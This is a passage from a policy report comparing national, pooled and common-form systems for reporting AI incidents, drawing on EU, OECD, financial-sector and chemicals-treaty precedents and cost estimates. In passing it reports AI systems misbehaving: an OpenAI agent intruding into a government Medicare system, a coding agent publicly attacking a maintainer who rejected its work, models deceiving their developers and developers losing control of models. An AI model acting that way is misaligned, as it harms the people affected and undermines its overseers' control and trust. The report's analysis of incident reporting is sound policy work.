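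Parliament has equal say over the bill and may want something different. Its industry and civil liberties committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, which CENTR read as inclined to keep the EU portal. Members presented the draft on 13 July and planned to negotiate amendments after the summer, according to *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that Parliament had still not adopted a position in late October. MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* lists a vote on 10 November in the internal market committee, but that committee only gives an opinion. Parliament and the Council cannot start talks until Parliament has its mandate, so Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, has little chance of getting the agreement it wanted this year.

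The central portal still has supporters. The EU's data protection authorities repeated in March that they favour a single entry point for reporting data breaches, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update March 2026* (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, backed an EU portal in *Digital Omnibus*, as long as it could exchange data with other systems. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique supported only a "technically minimalist" version in *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

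None of the official versions includes AI incidents. Luxembourg's general regulator, which also supervises AI products, asked the Commission to add them, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) made the same request on behalf of the technology industry. Leaving them out could split the record of a single event. If an AI agent broke into a public body's website in Lisbon, that body might have to report a cyber incident to the Portuguese authorities, while the developer reported to the AI Office in Brussels. The two reports might not refer to each other or identify the same cause.

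### Which arguments apply to AI

The largest AI developers offer their models in nearly every country, so the claim that few firms work across borders is wrong for them. Most are also based outside the EU, which puts them in the small group that CENTR expects to benefit from a central portal. European AI firms can also have to report in several countries, because Article 73 requires them to report to the country where the incident occurred, not to their home country. A fault in one recruitment tool could lead to reports in six countries. The argument still holds for small companies with customers in a single country, and there will be many of those once the high-risk rules apply.

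Anyone who wants AI reports to go only to national authorities must also decide which country's authority should receive them. Reporting only to the developer's home country would avoid duplicate filings, but Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach from the US government, if at all. Inside the EU, much of the work would fall to Ireland, where, according to The Paypers, most American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters. Reporting to the country where harm occurs would have given Australia its own report. But it would require dozens of filings when one fault affects many countries, and it would miss dangerous behaviour that a developer catches in its own laboratory, because that has harmed nobody abroad. The six governments could mostly avoid this choice because their firms usually operate and are attacked in the same country.

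Firms' trust in national cyber response teams carries over only partly to AI incidents. A firm that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim and wants help. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported an intrusion of which it was the source, and the victim was a government agency, so it had less reason to see the authorities as a source of help. The argument from trust applies better when someone steals a model's weights, because the developer then needs the same help as any other hacked company. It also has some force for evaluation reports, which still depend largely on developers' goodwill. Hospitals and other organisations that use AI will also often find it easier to report a problem to an authority in their own country, in their own language.

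The security argument changes too, since a weakness in a widely used model already affects many countries wherever governments keep the reports.

National competence is a stronger argument outside Europe, where no common parliament or court could oversee a shared recipient. Within the EU, governments have not applied it consistently. In June 2026 the Council, where all six opponents of the cyber portal sit, approved the law that gave the AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems. One likely reason is that few countries had existing AI structures to displace, whereas the six stressed that "operational and efficient national structures are already in place" for cyber incidents. If so, governments may find it easier to pool AI reports now than after Australia and others have built regulators with their own staff and reporting systems.

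The advice to align the rules before building a portal applies most strongly to AI. California and the EU define an incident so differently that a portal could forward a developer's account to both even if the event was not reportable in both. For cyber incidents, the six governments proposed a common set of data that firms would submit to separate national authorities, which is already close to a common form.

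## The case for one common form and many recipients

A common form would let a developer describe an incident once and send the same answers to every authority entitled to them. Supporters of this middle position want governments to agree on the questions and how to define their terms. Each authority would still receive the report directly from the developer and decide under its own law how to respond. It would forward a report only when the report concerned another country.

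In March 2024, before most AI reporting laws, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, urged US policymakers to set up a similar "federated" system covering every sector. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* describes a system in which companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations could report voluntarily, and members of the public could report too. All reports would use a single classification, and an independent agency would investigate the worst incidents. Dixon and Frase drew partly on American health care, where reliance on voluntary reporting left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. Their plan was for one country, whose government could impose the classification, whereas separate countries would have to negotiate one.

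### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD published a form for reporting AI incidents in March 2025. Its designers gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

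Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. The person reporting must give:

- a title
- a description
- supporting material, such as links or documents
- their own details and their relation to the incident
- the AI system's part in it (for example direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, misuse or human error)
- its severity, on a scale that runs from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm, such as physical, psychological, economic or environmental harm, or harm to human rights

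The "hazard" option matters because it makes room for near misses, which the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

The other 22 criteria are optional. Some cover the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that built or deployed it. Others cover the damage, including the number of deaths or the money lost, who was affected, any harm to human rights and whether critical infrastructure was involved. A further group covers the industry, the business function, how widely the system was used and which of the OECD's AI principles the incident touches. The technical criteria cover misuse, training data, the model, its licence, its task, its degree of autonomy and any interaction between AI systems. The form ends with space for actions taken, steps to reproduce the incident and anything else.

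Perset and colleagues kept the list of mandatory criteria short so that anyone could report, including a patient or job applicant who may not know which model caused the problem. As a result, a valid report can omit the date, country, system and developer, and two authorities holding such reports might not realise that they describe the same event. The OECD allows governments to make more of the criteria mandatory, and a law aimed at developers could reasonably require all four.

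The form would also have missed an important fact about the Medicare breach, which is when OpenAI discovered it. The form's only date is that of the "first known occurrence". OpenAI could have recorded a highly autonomous agent, a government system and the date of the intrusion, and completed all 29 fields, without disclosing that it had known about the breach for 29 days.

The OECD meant the framework to complement national reporting schemes, and the EU appears to have come closest to adopting it. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) says incident monitoring under the AI Act seeks to align with the framework "wherever possible". But the Commission has written its own template for high-risk systems and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The OECD plans to use the criteria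 in its incident monitor. According to *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the monitor will gradually take in reports from outside contributors as well as the press.

### FIRE's 87 items and three stages

Finance has a longer form, the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*, which the Financial Stability Board published in April 2025. The Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. *FIRE* covers "operational incidents", meaning failures of people, processes or systems that harm a firm enough to need a response, including cyberattacks and ordinary breakdowns. It has 87 items, of which 39 are optional at every stage. Firms complete the rest in stages as they learn more.

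| Part of the form | Required in the first report | Added in the intermediate report | Added in the final report | Examples of optional items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting, and to whom | Firm's name and type, recipients, a contact person | Nothing | Nothing | Parent company, country, earlier recipients |
| What happened | Title, description, stage, status, time of report | Type of incident, how the firm found it, why it is reportable, actions taken and planned, time of resolution | Times of detection and closure, public reaction, statements issued, other bodies told | Time of occurrence, technical traces such as IP addresses |
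| Effects | Severity on a six-level scale | Services disrupted, for how long, number and share of users affected, geographic spread | Other parties and resources affected | Financial loss, transactions affected |
| Causes and lessons | Nothing | Nothing | Causes, their origin, lessons, remedial actions | Identity of whoever was responsible, attachments |

A firm must complete 19 items in the first report, 33 by the intermediate stage and 48 in the final one, counting technical entries such as language and currency codes. The Board kept the first report short because a firm in the middle of an incident knows little and should be fixing the problem. An authority can still require any optional item at any stage.

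FIRE also separates the event from its cause. Many existing forms list "phishing" as a type of incident, although it describes how an attacker got in. Under FIRE, a firm would first report a data breach and add the phishing later, perhaps after a review. An AI developer would benefit from the same separation, since it may know within hours what an agent did but need weeks to work out why.

FIRE's most useful fields for pooled reporting are those about recipients. The firm lists every authority that should receive the report, and each recipient can see the others on the list. If a second authority's duty to report starts later, the firm sends it the report and notes who received earlier ones. Another field shows which rule made the incident reportable for each recipient. Hidden fields let an authority forward the report and mark it as forwarded, so the new reader knows it did not come directly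 from the firm. But a firm can send a single report to several authorities only when all of them are at the same reporting stage. If one wants a final report while another still expects an intermediate one, the firm must send two.

The Financial Stability Board does not collect reports or set reporting deadlines or thresholds. Authorities can adopt as much of FIRE as they like, although full alignment means adding no questions of their own. Even if no country adopted FIRE, a bank could use it internally to translate between national forms.

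The UK is the clearest adopter so far. In March 2026 its three financial authorities published joint rules that take effect on 18 March 2027, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS26/2* (2026). The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) explains that firms will complete one form in three phases, instead of the three separate reports the regulator first proposed. They will submit it on one platform, which will automatically share it with the other authorities. Each authority keeps its own thresholds. The rules are close to what supporters of a common form want for AI, but all three authorities are in one country, and the system has not started yet.

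FIRE would need changes before AI developers could use it. Most of its questions about effects concern disruption to the reporting firm's own services, and the Medicare breach did not disrupt any of OpenAI's services. FIRE also has no questions about a model's autonomy or training. A form for AI could take its subject matter from the OECD and its stages, dates and recipient fields from FIRE.

### Accepting a report made under another law

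Governments can also reduce repeat filings by accepting a report made under a different law. Article 73 of the EU AI Act does this for some providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU legislation, requiring a separate report only for incidents that involve fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* applies this to financial firms, which already report under DORA. A bank would normally report an AI system crash only under DORA, but it would also have to report under the AI Act if the system refused loans on discriminatory grounds.

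California's SB 53 has a similar clause. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that complying with a designated federal standard is then enough. The office has little to designate, because there is no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

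The EU accepts reports made under other EU laws, and California can accept compliance with federal laws, but neither clause applies across national borders. A developer therefore cannot meet EU reporting requirements by reporting to California.

Equivalence can also leave an authority without a copy of a report. If a federal agency received a report and did not forward it, California's officials might never see it, even though the developer had complied with state law. A common form avoids this because adding a recipient takes the developer almost no extra work. Governments that want to keep equivalence could accept each other's filings on condition that they receive a copy at the same time. The EU's rule for the most capable models already allows for more than one recipient. Article 55, as quoted by act legal, requires developers to report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national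 competent authorities".

### Choosing what to pass on

FIRE has fields for forwarding a report, but the Financial Stability Board lets each authority decide when to forward one. It advises authorities to sign sharing agreements first, limit access to people who need the information, and tell the firm when its report has been passed on. Security measures are also decided locally, according to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026). The middle position therefore avoids the single large target that worried the six European governments, but it puts copies in many places, some of which will be less secure than others.

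One possible rule for AI is the eight criteria from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested them on ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The assessor first checks that AI contributed to the incident and that no legal exclusion applies. Three kinds of event then go straight to international escalation, even if no one has confirmed harm: a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model.

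For anything else, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges any it finds together with the new one. The assessor then rates the harm and checks whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is permanent. Severe or catastrophic harm that crosses borders calls for escalation. A near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere leads to an alert to other countries.

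The team escalated five of the ten incidents, flagged two for an alert and discarded three. The five were:

- a cyber-espionage campaign in which Chinese-linked attackers used Claude
- the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence
- a network of websites that planted Kremlin propaganda in the material AI models learn from

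One of the two alerts was about Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers reached an exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had followed, but an attacker could have done a lot with the tokens. The other alert was about a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI, a military targeting system outside the scope of civilian rules, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the last case, AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

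Both gradual harms in the sample, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, reached escalation only because the team had grouped many small cases. Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but a single image would have scored two or three on the five-level severity scale. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but in any one conversation nobody could tell whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

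Because the EU AI Act and SB 53 lack this step, Gomez and colleagues expect them to miss harm that builds up slowly. On the severity scale, each of the two cases scored three in several categories and four in none, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity and no way to add scores across categories. Escalating them therefore depended on a judgment that the total was severe, and other assessors might have judged differently. The team designed the criteria and chose the ten incidents itself, so the results show where the criteria have problems but not how often they would fail.

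Harm of this kind also has no clear beginning or end. Because people use chatbots everywhere, the harm always meets the test for spread across borders, and an authority would have to raise the alarm either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud against a normal level and react when losses rise unusually far above it. AI developers would first have to count the same things. OpenAI publishes figures on signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment", which only partly overlaps with those signs.

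The middle position makes it difficult to group reports. If each authority forwards only reports that look serious on their own, nobody groups the small cases spread across twenty countries. Authorities could solve this by sharing a short entry for every report, with the date, country, system and type of harm, and sending the full report only when the criteria call for it. Three of those four fields are optional on the OECD's form. Even this version would need a small custodian to keep the shared list.

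### When laws define an incident differently

The main objection is that a common form cannot work while laws define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's definition with those in the EU AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and concluded that the inconsistencies create "genuine friction". A developer could complete the form correctly and still not know which authorities were entitled to it. The form's wording can also mislead, because "serious incident" is both one of the OECD's severity levels and the legal term that triggers a report under the EU AI Act. A developer that chose it might seem to concede that the EU rule applied. FIRE largely avoids this problem by using a scale from "nil" to "extreme", which rates how far up the firm's management the response had to go.

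The UK's experience partly supports the objection. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority proposed different definitions of an operational incident, and firms complained about the cost. The Financial Conduct Authority then changed its definition to match the Prudential Regulation Authority's. Two regulators in one country could do that in a single consultation, but the EU and California would each have to amend or reinterpret a statute.

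Supporters can reply that the form should collect facts and leave the legal test to each authority. The EU and California could each apply their own threshold to the same number of deaths. DORA's thresholds are already largely numerical, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or more than 24 hours of disruption. FIRE's field for why each recipient is entitled to a report would then record where the laws differ. The number of deaths is optional on the OECD's form, so governments would have to make it mandatory.

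A common form works well for deaths, outages and financial losses, but less well where the reporting trigger is a legal judgment. Gomez and colleagues point out that before developers could apply the EU's test for breaches of fundamental rights, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in a developer's data. California's rule on models that deceive their developers depends on whether the deception "materially" raised catastrophic risk. Two authorities could read the same completed form and reach opposite conclusions on such questions.

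## How much duplicate work and cost would pooling remove?

Supporters of an international custodian and of a common form both expect companies to spend less time on paperwork, while supporters of national reporting doubt there is much duplicate work to remove. There is little direct evidence on AI. When the European Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) said there were no reliable figures for what the Act costs companies, since most of it did not yet apply. The best estimates come from European rules on cyberattacks and technology failures, where officials have estimated the cost of both national reporting and a single portal.

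### The financial supervisors' study

DORA, the EU's law on technology failures in finance, required the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banks, securities markets, and insurance and pensions, to study whether firms should report to one EU hub. Their *Report on the feasibility for further centralisation of reporting*, published in January 2025, compares three arrangements.

- **National reporting.** A firm reports to one national authority, which passes the report to the EU supervisors and to any other authority entitled to it. DORA required this from 17 January 2025, so the supervisors treated it as the starting point.
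- **Automatic data sharing.** The firm still reports to its national authority. The authority enters the report once in a shared system, which sends it to everyone else.
- **Single hub.** The firm files directly with the EU, and national authorities read the report there.

Even the national arrangement includes a common database, because national authorities pass reports into a tool built on ENISA's existing system. So none of the three arrangements matches what the strictest supporters of national reporting want.

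The supervisors surveyed financial, cybersecurity and other authorities in spring 2023 and received 40 responses from 28 jurisdictions. In 2024 they sent a questionnaire to groups representing firms, consumers and academics, and received 18 individual replies and a joint one from the banking group. They also identified ten software products that might be suitable, and four of the vendors replied. The consultancy Gartner made a separate assessment.

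They extrapolated the costs from what they were spending on their own tool, figures from several national authorities and the European Central Bank (ECB), and earlier data projects. DORA had not started, so they didn't know how many incidents firms would report, and nobody had designed the hub in detail.

| | National reporting | Automatic data sharing | Single hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the EU system | €0.4 million | €0.6 million | €9.5 million |
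| Building national systems | €11.3 million | €8.7 million | None counted |
| **Total to build** | **€11.7 million** | **€9.3 million** | **€9.5 million** |
| Running the EU system, per year | €0.08 million | €0.12 million | €1.9 million |
| Running national systems, per year | €2.26 million | €1.74 million | None counted |
| **Total to run, per year** | **€2.34 million** | **€1.86 million** | **€1.9 million** |
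| Time needed | Required from January 2025 | About three years | Five years or more |

The supervisors concluded that all three were feasible and that their costs were similar. The running costs add little evidence of this similarity, since the supervisors set them at a fifth of the building costs in every case.

A hub costs almost as much as the national systems because it has to take over work that national authorities already do. More than 20,000 financial firms fall under DORA. A hub would have to register them, check who may act for each one, control which supervisors can read which reports, and run a help desk in every EU language. The software is cheap by comparison, with vendors quoting between €125,000 and €180,000 a year. National authorities would also keep their own systems for following up incidents, which the supervisors left out of the table because any arrangement would need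 them.

A hub looks like a worse investment once money already spent is taken into account. By the time the study appeared, national authorities had built or were finishing systems to meet the January 2025 deadline. Moving to a hub would then cost €9.5 million and save €0.44 million a year, so it would take more than 21 years to pay off. The supervisors put it at more than 20 years, "if ever". Data sharing looked more cost-effective because they could add it to the existing tool in steps.

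A hub would also take longer because the EU would first have to amend DORA, whereas data sharing needed only minor legal changes. Governments would need to agree on how a banking group could file one report covering subsidiaries in several countries, and the supervisors expected this to be contentious.

Gartner viewed the hub more favourably. It judged that one sophisticated system would be cheaper in the long run than dozens or hundreds of simple local ones, and that the cost of any of them was negligible compared with the damage a slow response could do. But Gartner did not design the system or interview the main parties in depth, and it concluded that no arrangement was best for everyone. Among the stakeholders who gave a preference, ten chose the hub, seven chose data sharing and two chose national reporting. One of them was content with either of the more centralised options. The authorities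 surveyed in 2023 valued quicker access to reports most and lower costs least.

The table covers only what public authorities spend, so it can't show how much time firms would save. DORA had already removed much of the duplication by giving each firm one authority to report to and one standard template. The remaining duplication fell on groups with subsidiaries supervised in several countries or sectors, and on firms in countries that also require a report to the cybersecurity authority. The supervisors did not know how many firms that was, but they roughly estimated that a fifth of incidents would cross borders.

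For AI, the argument about money already spent is much weaker, because few governments have built reporting systems. The supervisors noted that a hub would have cost less if countries had skipped the national systems. The saving would still have been modest, at €2.2 million in building costs, or about €80,000 per member state, and €16,000 a year per state after that. A hub for the few companies that train the most capable models could be much cheaper because it would have few firms to register, but one for every provider of high-risk systems would face the same costs as the financial hub.

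### The Commission's price for one portal

The Commission made its own cost and staffing estimates when it proposed the EU portal for cyber incidents, and repeated them to national officials in slides dated 13 February 2026. ENISA would spend €6 million to build the portal and €500,000 to add each further law, and would need eight staff to maintain it. A national platform would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up and need two to four staff, even if it covered only two or three laws.

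Multiplied by 27 countries, and using the €70,000 a year that the Commission assumed for each member of staff, the figures are as follows.

| | One EU portal | 27 national platforms, lowest estimate | 27 national platforms, highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | €6 million | €4.05 million | €40.5 million |
| Staff | 8 | 54 | 108 |
| Staff cost per year | €0.56 million | €3.78 million | €7.56 million |
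| Total over ten years | €11.6 million | €41.9 million | €116.1 million |

The Commission assumed that a national platform would cost €550,000 on average to build, so 27 of them would cost about €15 million, or €9 million more than the portal. The portal is cheaper to build only if the average national platform costs more than about €222,000, and the lowest estimate is below that. The portal's main advantage is the saving on staff, which holds across the whole range of estimates.

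These figures come from an institution that was trying to persuade governments to accept the portal, and they favour it. The totals are based on the portal replacing national platforms, but a country that connected its existing platform to the portal would still pay for that platform. The estimate for the portal may also be too low. The Commission described it as similar to the financial supervisors' figures, yet its portal would serve at least 160,000 firms for €6 million and eight staff, while the supervisors' hub would serve about 20,000 for €9.5 million plus €1.9 million a year. If registering firms is the main expense, the larger system should cost more. Digital identity tools might explain part of the gap, since the Commission planned to let firms log in with them and the supervisors thought similar tools could cut the cost of a hub.

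The Council's position of October 2026 would put an entry point in every member state, an arrangement the Commission had priced at €15 million. On those figures, each government would give up a saving of about €330,000, plus the cost of a few staff, to keep receiving reports itself. That is a small amount for a national government, which suggests that the cost of the systems will rarely settle the argument over pooling. Cost is also no obstacle to including AI, since adding the AI Act to an existing EU portal would cost about €18,500 per member state on the Commission's figures.

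### What companies would save

The Commission's case for the portal rested mainly on savings for companies. It cited a study by ECSO, a European cybersecurity association, in which 82% of the organisations surveyed had to notify more than one authority of a cyber incident and 21% had to notify five. This can be true even if, as the six governments said, most firms operate in one country or only a few, because a firm in a single country may have to notify its cybersecurity authority, its data protection authority and its sector regulator.

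A 2025 consultation on EU cybersecurity law supports this reading. The Commission asked companies and business associations to rate different reporting platforms from one to six. A national platform covering all relevant laws scored 4.78, an EU platform covering all of them scored 4.62, and an EU platform for NIS2 alone scored 4.30. The businesses seem to have cared more about combining laws than combining countries. Probably few of them were as international as the largest AI developers, who might answer differently.

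To put a value on the savings, the Commission assumed that reporting one incident takes 12 hours of staff time, worth about €440, and that a single portal would halve this. It then made two estimates of the total:

- **€294,800 a year**, based on the 1,340 incident reports that ENISA's database collected for 2024
- **€41.5 million a year**, based on 160,000 firms with an average of 1.18 incidents each, all of them reported

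The second estimate is about 140 times the first, solely because it assumes more incidents. The lower estimate uses ENISA's database, which mostly holds reports passed on by national authorities and probably misses some. The higher estimate relies on a survey by Cloudflare, a company that sells security services, and many of the incidents its respondents counted were probably too minor to report. Slides from December 2025 gave officials only the higher estimate and described its underlying assumption as conservative.

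The assumption that a portal would halve the work is also doubtful. The 12 hours include deciding whether an incident is reportable and under which laws, collecting the information, and submitting the report. The portal would leave each law's requirements unchanged, so a firm would still have to check them and collect the information for each. Filing one report instead of two, as the Commission argued firms could, would halve the submissions but not necessarily the hours.

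On the other hand, the estimate leaves out legal advice and in-house software. Small and medium-sized firms told the Commission that reporting an incident could cost them between €500 and €35,000 in all. Larger companies and other participants in a Commission workshop listed the same kinds of expense but couldn't estimate the amounts.

DIGITALEUROPE supported the portal but argued for further simplification, with one template in line with international standards and deadlines that no longer force companies to file updates too early. Both changes would require amending the laws or the rules made under them.

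### The American inventory

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which set up a council of federal agencies to reduce duplicate reporting requirements. The Department of Homeland Security published the results in September 2023 as *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, which listed 45 federal requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. The rules differed in what counted as an incident, how soon a company had to report it and what the report had to contain.

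The department recommended a model definition, deadline and form, and a study of whether a single portal would work. It also asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to common rules. Agencies did not have to follow the recommendations.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had to write the main rule meant to reduce this overlap under the same Act. The Act excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given another agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share reports with CISA. CISA published a draft in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. The rule was still unfinished two years after the inventory, even though all the agencies answered to the same president and Congress.

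The inventory counted rules but didn't measure how many hours of work they require. Different rules on the list apply to a pipeline operator and a bank, so the count also doesn't show how many reports a typical company files.

### An illustration: one incident, four authorities

Suppose a developer loses control of an AI model and someone dies as a result. Assuming the New York and Australian rules are in force, the developer reports to the EU's AI Office, California, New York and Australia. The numbers below are assumptions, except for the 48 shared questions, which match the number of items that FIRE, the financial form, requires by the final report.

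Each authority asks 60 questions, of which 48 are the same everywhere and 12 are specific to that authority, such as the legal ground for the report or the number of local victims. Each answer takes five minutes to write. The developer spends 300 hours investigating the incident and, for each authority, five hours working out what the law requires and ten hours answering questions afterwards.

| | Four separate forms | Common form with local additions | One filing without local additions |
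|---|---|---|---|
| Entries to fill in | 4 × 60 = 240 | 48 + (4 × 12) = 96 | 48 |
| Filling them in | 20 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Checking four laws | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Investigating | 300 hours | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| Answering later questions | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| **Total** | **380 hours** | **368 hours** | **364 hours** |

The common form removes 144 of the 240 entries, or 60%. A single filing would remove another 48, but only if all four authorities gave up their own questions. A custodian that forwarded reports under existing laws would still have to collect the local answers. The developer would fill in 96 entries, as with the common form, and the only saving would be submitting them once instead of four times. Most of the reduction in paperwork therefore comes from agreeing on the questions, and little from having a single recipient.

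The saving depends on how much the laws differ. If half of each form were local, the common form would need 150 entries (30 shared and 120 local) and would save 38%. The saving also grows with the number of authorities. With ten authorities and the original split, separate forms would need 600 entries and the common form would need 168.

A common form would save 12 hours and a single filing would save 16, only about 3% and 4% of the whole job. For a minor fault that took 30 hours to investigate, the same savings would be 11% and 15%. At the Commission's rate of €36.50 an hour, 12 hours are worth €438, which is trivial for a company such as OpenAI but might be noticeable to a small firm selling recruitment software in six countries.

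Hours saved early in an incident may be worth more than this suggests. Companies told the Commission that their incident response staff lose time to reporting during the emergency. But a single filing could make the first days harder if it had to meet the strictest deadline. Deadlines in this case could range from 24 hours in California to ten days under the EU's voluntary code. Unless governments align their deadlines or accept the report in stages, the developer would have to send all four authorities an account that it expects to correct.

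### Investigating and answering questions

Pooling would have saved OpenAI almost no work in the Medicare case, because the company emailed one agency and had no form to complete. The parliamentary inquiry that followed would have gone ahead under any reporting system.

Both EU plans would leave this later work with national authorities. The financial supervisors expected those authorities to remain the first point of contact for follow-up even with a single hub. A developer that filed once could therefore still receive the same question from four governments. A shared file would help if each authority could see what the others had asked, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

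The ECB has gone further with the eurozone's largest banks, which it supervises itself. Before DORA, according to the European Supervisory Authorities, a banking group reported a serious cyber incident once for the whole group, with a first report within two hours, an interim one within ten working days and a final one within 30. Where a country had its own reporting rules, the bank reported to the national authority, which forwarded the information. A joint team of ECB and national staff then followed up, so the bank did not have to explain itself to each country separately.

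Banks sent a spreadsheet by encrypted email, and the reports were stored in a central archive. Encryption problems created extra work and some banks' reports were of poor quality, but the system still showed that a small number of large companies can report to a shared recipient without an expensive portal. The saving on follow-up came from the joint team, which was possible because the ECB has legal authority over these banks. No single body has similar authority over AI developers across the EU, the United States and Australia.

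Pooling evaluation reports could save more than pooling incident reports. When one government accepts another's tests, the developer avoids repeating the tests as well as the paperwork. Countries already do this with safety tests on chemicals.

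## Do treaties keep their own authority when they share a secretariat?

Governments are unlikely to give up control of their own rules for modest savings in paperwork. Three chemicals treaties help test whether sharing a secretariat requires them to. Since February 2012, one staff in Geneva has served the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention on trade in dangerous chemicals, and the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic substances that stay in the environment for years and build up in the body. The treaties remain legally separate. Their members pooled mostly administration, one of the five functions that countries can pool, so the case is a better guide to sharing staff than to sharing decisions.

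### Ten years to merge three offices

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) employs most of the staff of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm treaties. In February 2002 its governing council encouraged treaties on related subjects to cooperate, while accepting that each answers only to its own conference of the parties, the regular meeting where member governments make decisions. In 2005 the Rotterdam and Stockholm staffs joined Basel's in Geneva.

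A year later Switzerland, supported by Norway and Senegal, asked the Stockholm Convention's conference to agree to one head for all three secretariats. The conference did not accept the idea, according to a 2013 article by Franz Perrez, a Swiss official who favoured closer integration, for IISD, an institute that follows environmental negotiations. The parties instead set up a working group with 15 government representatives from each treaty, which met three times in 2007 and 2008.

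The three conferences then adopted the group's recommendations in nearly identical decisions, Basel in June 2008, Rotterdam that October and Stockholm in May 2009. These decisions created shared legal, computing, information and financial services on a trial basis. In February 2010 the conferences met at the same time in Bali, made the services permanent and agreed to a single executive head, which governments had turned down in 2006. They limited the post to two years, paid for it with voluntary contributions and planned to review it in 2013, so they could still end the arrangement.

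Jim Willis, who had run the chemicals control division of the US Environmental Protection Agency, took the post in April 2011. That December he proposed replacing the three secretariats with one staff divided into four branches for administration, convention operations, technical assistance and scientific support, according to IISD (2011). The new structure started in February 2012, ten months ahead of the deadline.

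The earlier arrangement, in which the three secretariats shared services but had separate heads, had worked badly. *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (Risby and Amador, 2013), which UNEP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) commissioned from two consultants, found that joint computing had stalled between 2008 and 2010. Staff lacked money and disagreed about whether to hire an outside provider. Work sped up once Willis arrived. Fundraising followed a similar course, and the secretariats never produced the joint strategy their parties had asked for.

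### What each treaty kept

The parties' decision on cooperation begins by noting "the legal autonomy of each" convention, according to the text published by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties. The differences that remained after the merger are easiest to see side by side. The membership figures come from SAICM's *The contributions of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions* (2018), a paper for a voluntary global programme on chemicals.

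| | Basel | Rotterdam | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1992 | 2004 | 2004 |
| Parties in January 2018 | 186 | 160 | 182 |
| Regular report from each government | Every year | None, but governments must notify the others of bans | Every four years |
| Committee on compliance in 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| Who employs the staff | UNEP | UNEP and FAO | UNEP |

The conferences of the parties to the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions now meet back to back every two years, with joint sessions on shared business. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24 April* (2017) describes one such meeting in Geneva, with more than 1,600 participants. Each conference had its own president and formally adopted its own decisions, even where the texts matched. Nine parties to Basel lacked valid credentials and could take part only as observers, compared with seven for each of the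 other two conventions.

The conferences handled budgets the same way. A single group negotiated the budgets for 2018 and 2019, which came to $29.5 million in core funding and $15.5 million in voluntary funds. Each conference then made its own budget decision.

The best evidence that the treaties kept their authority is how their parties handled compliance. Basel had a committee to examine whether governments meet their obligations, but in 2017 the parties to Rotterdam and Stockholm again failed to agree on one. Although the same staff served all three treaties and the delegates were in the same building, the governments that objected could still block a stricter system. By 2025, each treaty had its own compliance committee.

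The reporting duties also stayed separate, which matters more for AI. The decisions of 2008 and 2009 called for streamlined forms and a shared due date for Basel and Stockholm reports. Risby and Amador found this work behind schedule in 2012, with one report still due every year and the other every four years. A government that belonged to both treaties dealt with one office but still owed two reports. Sharing staff had not changed this because only the two treaties' conferences could change the reporting requirements.

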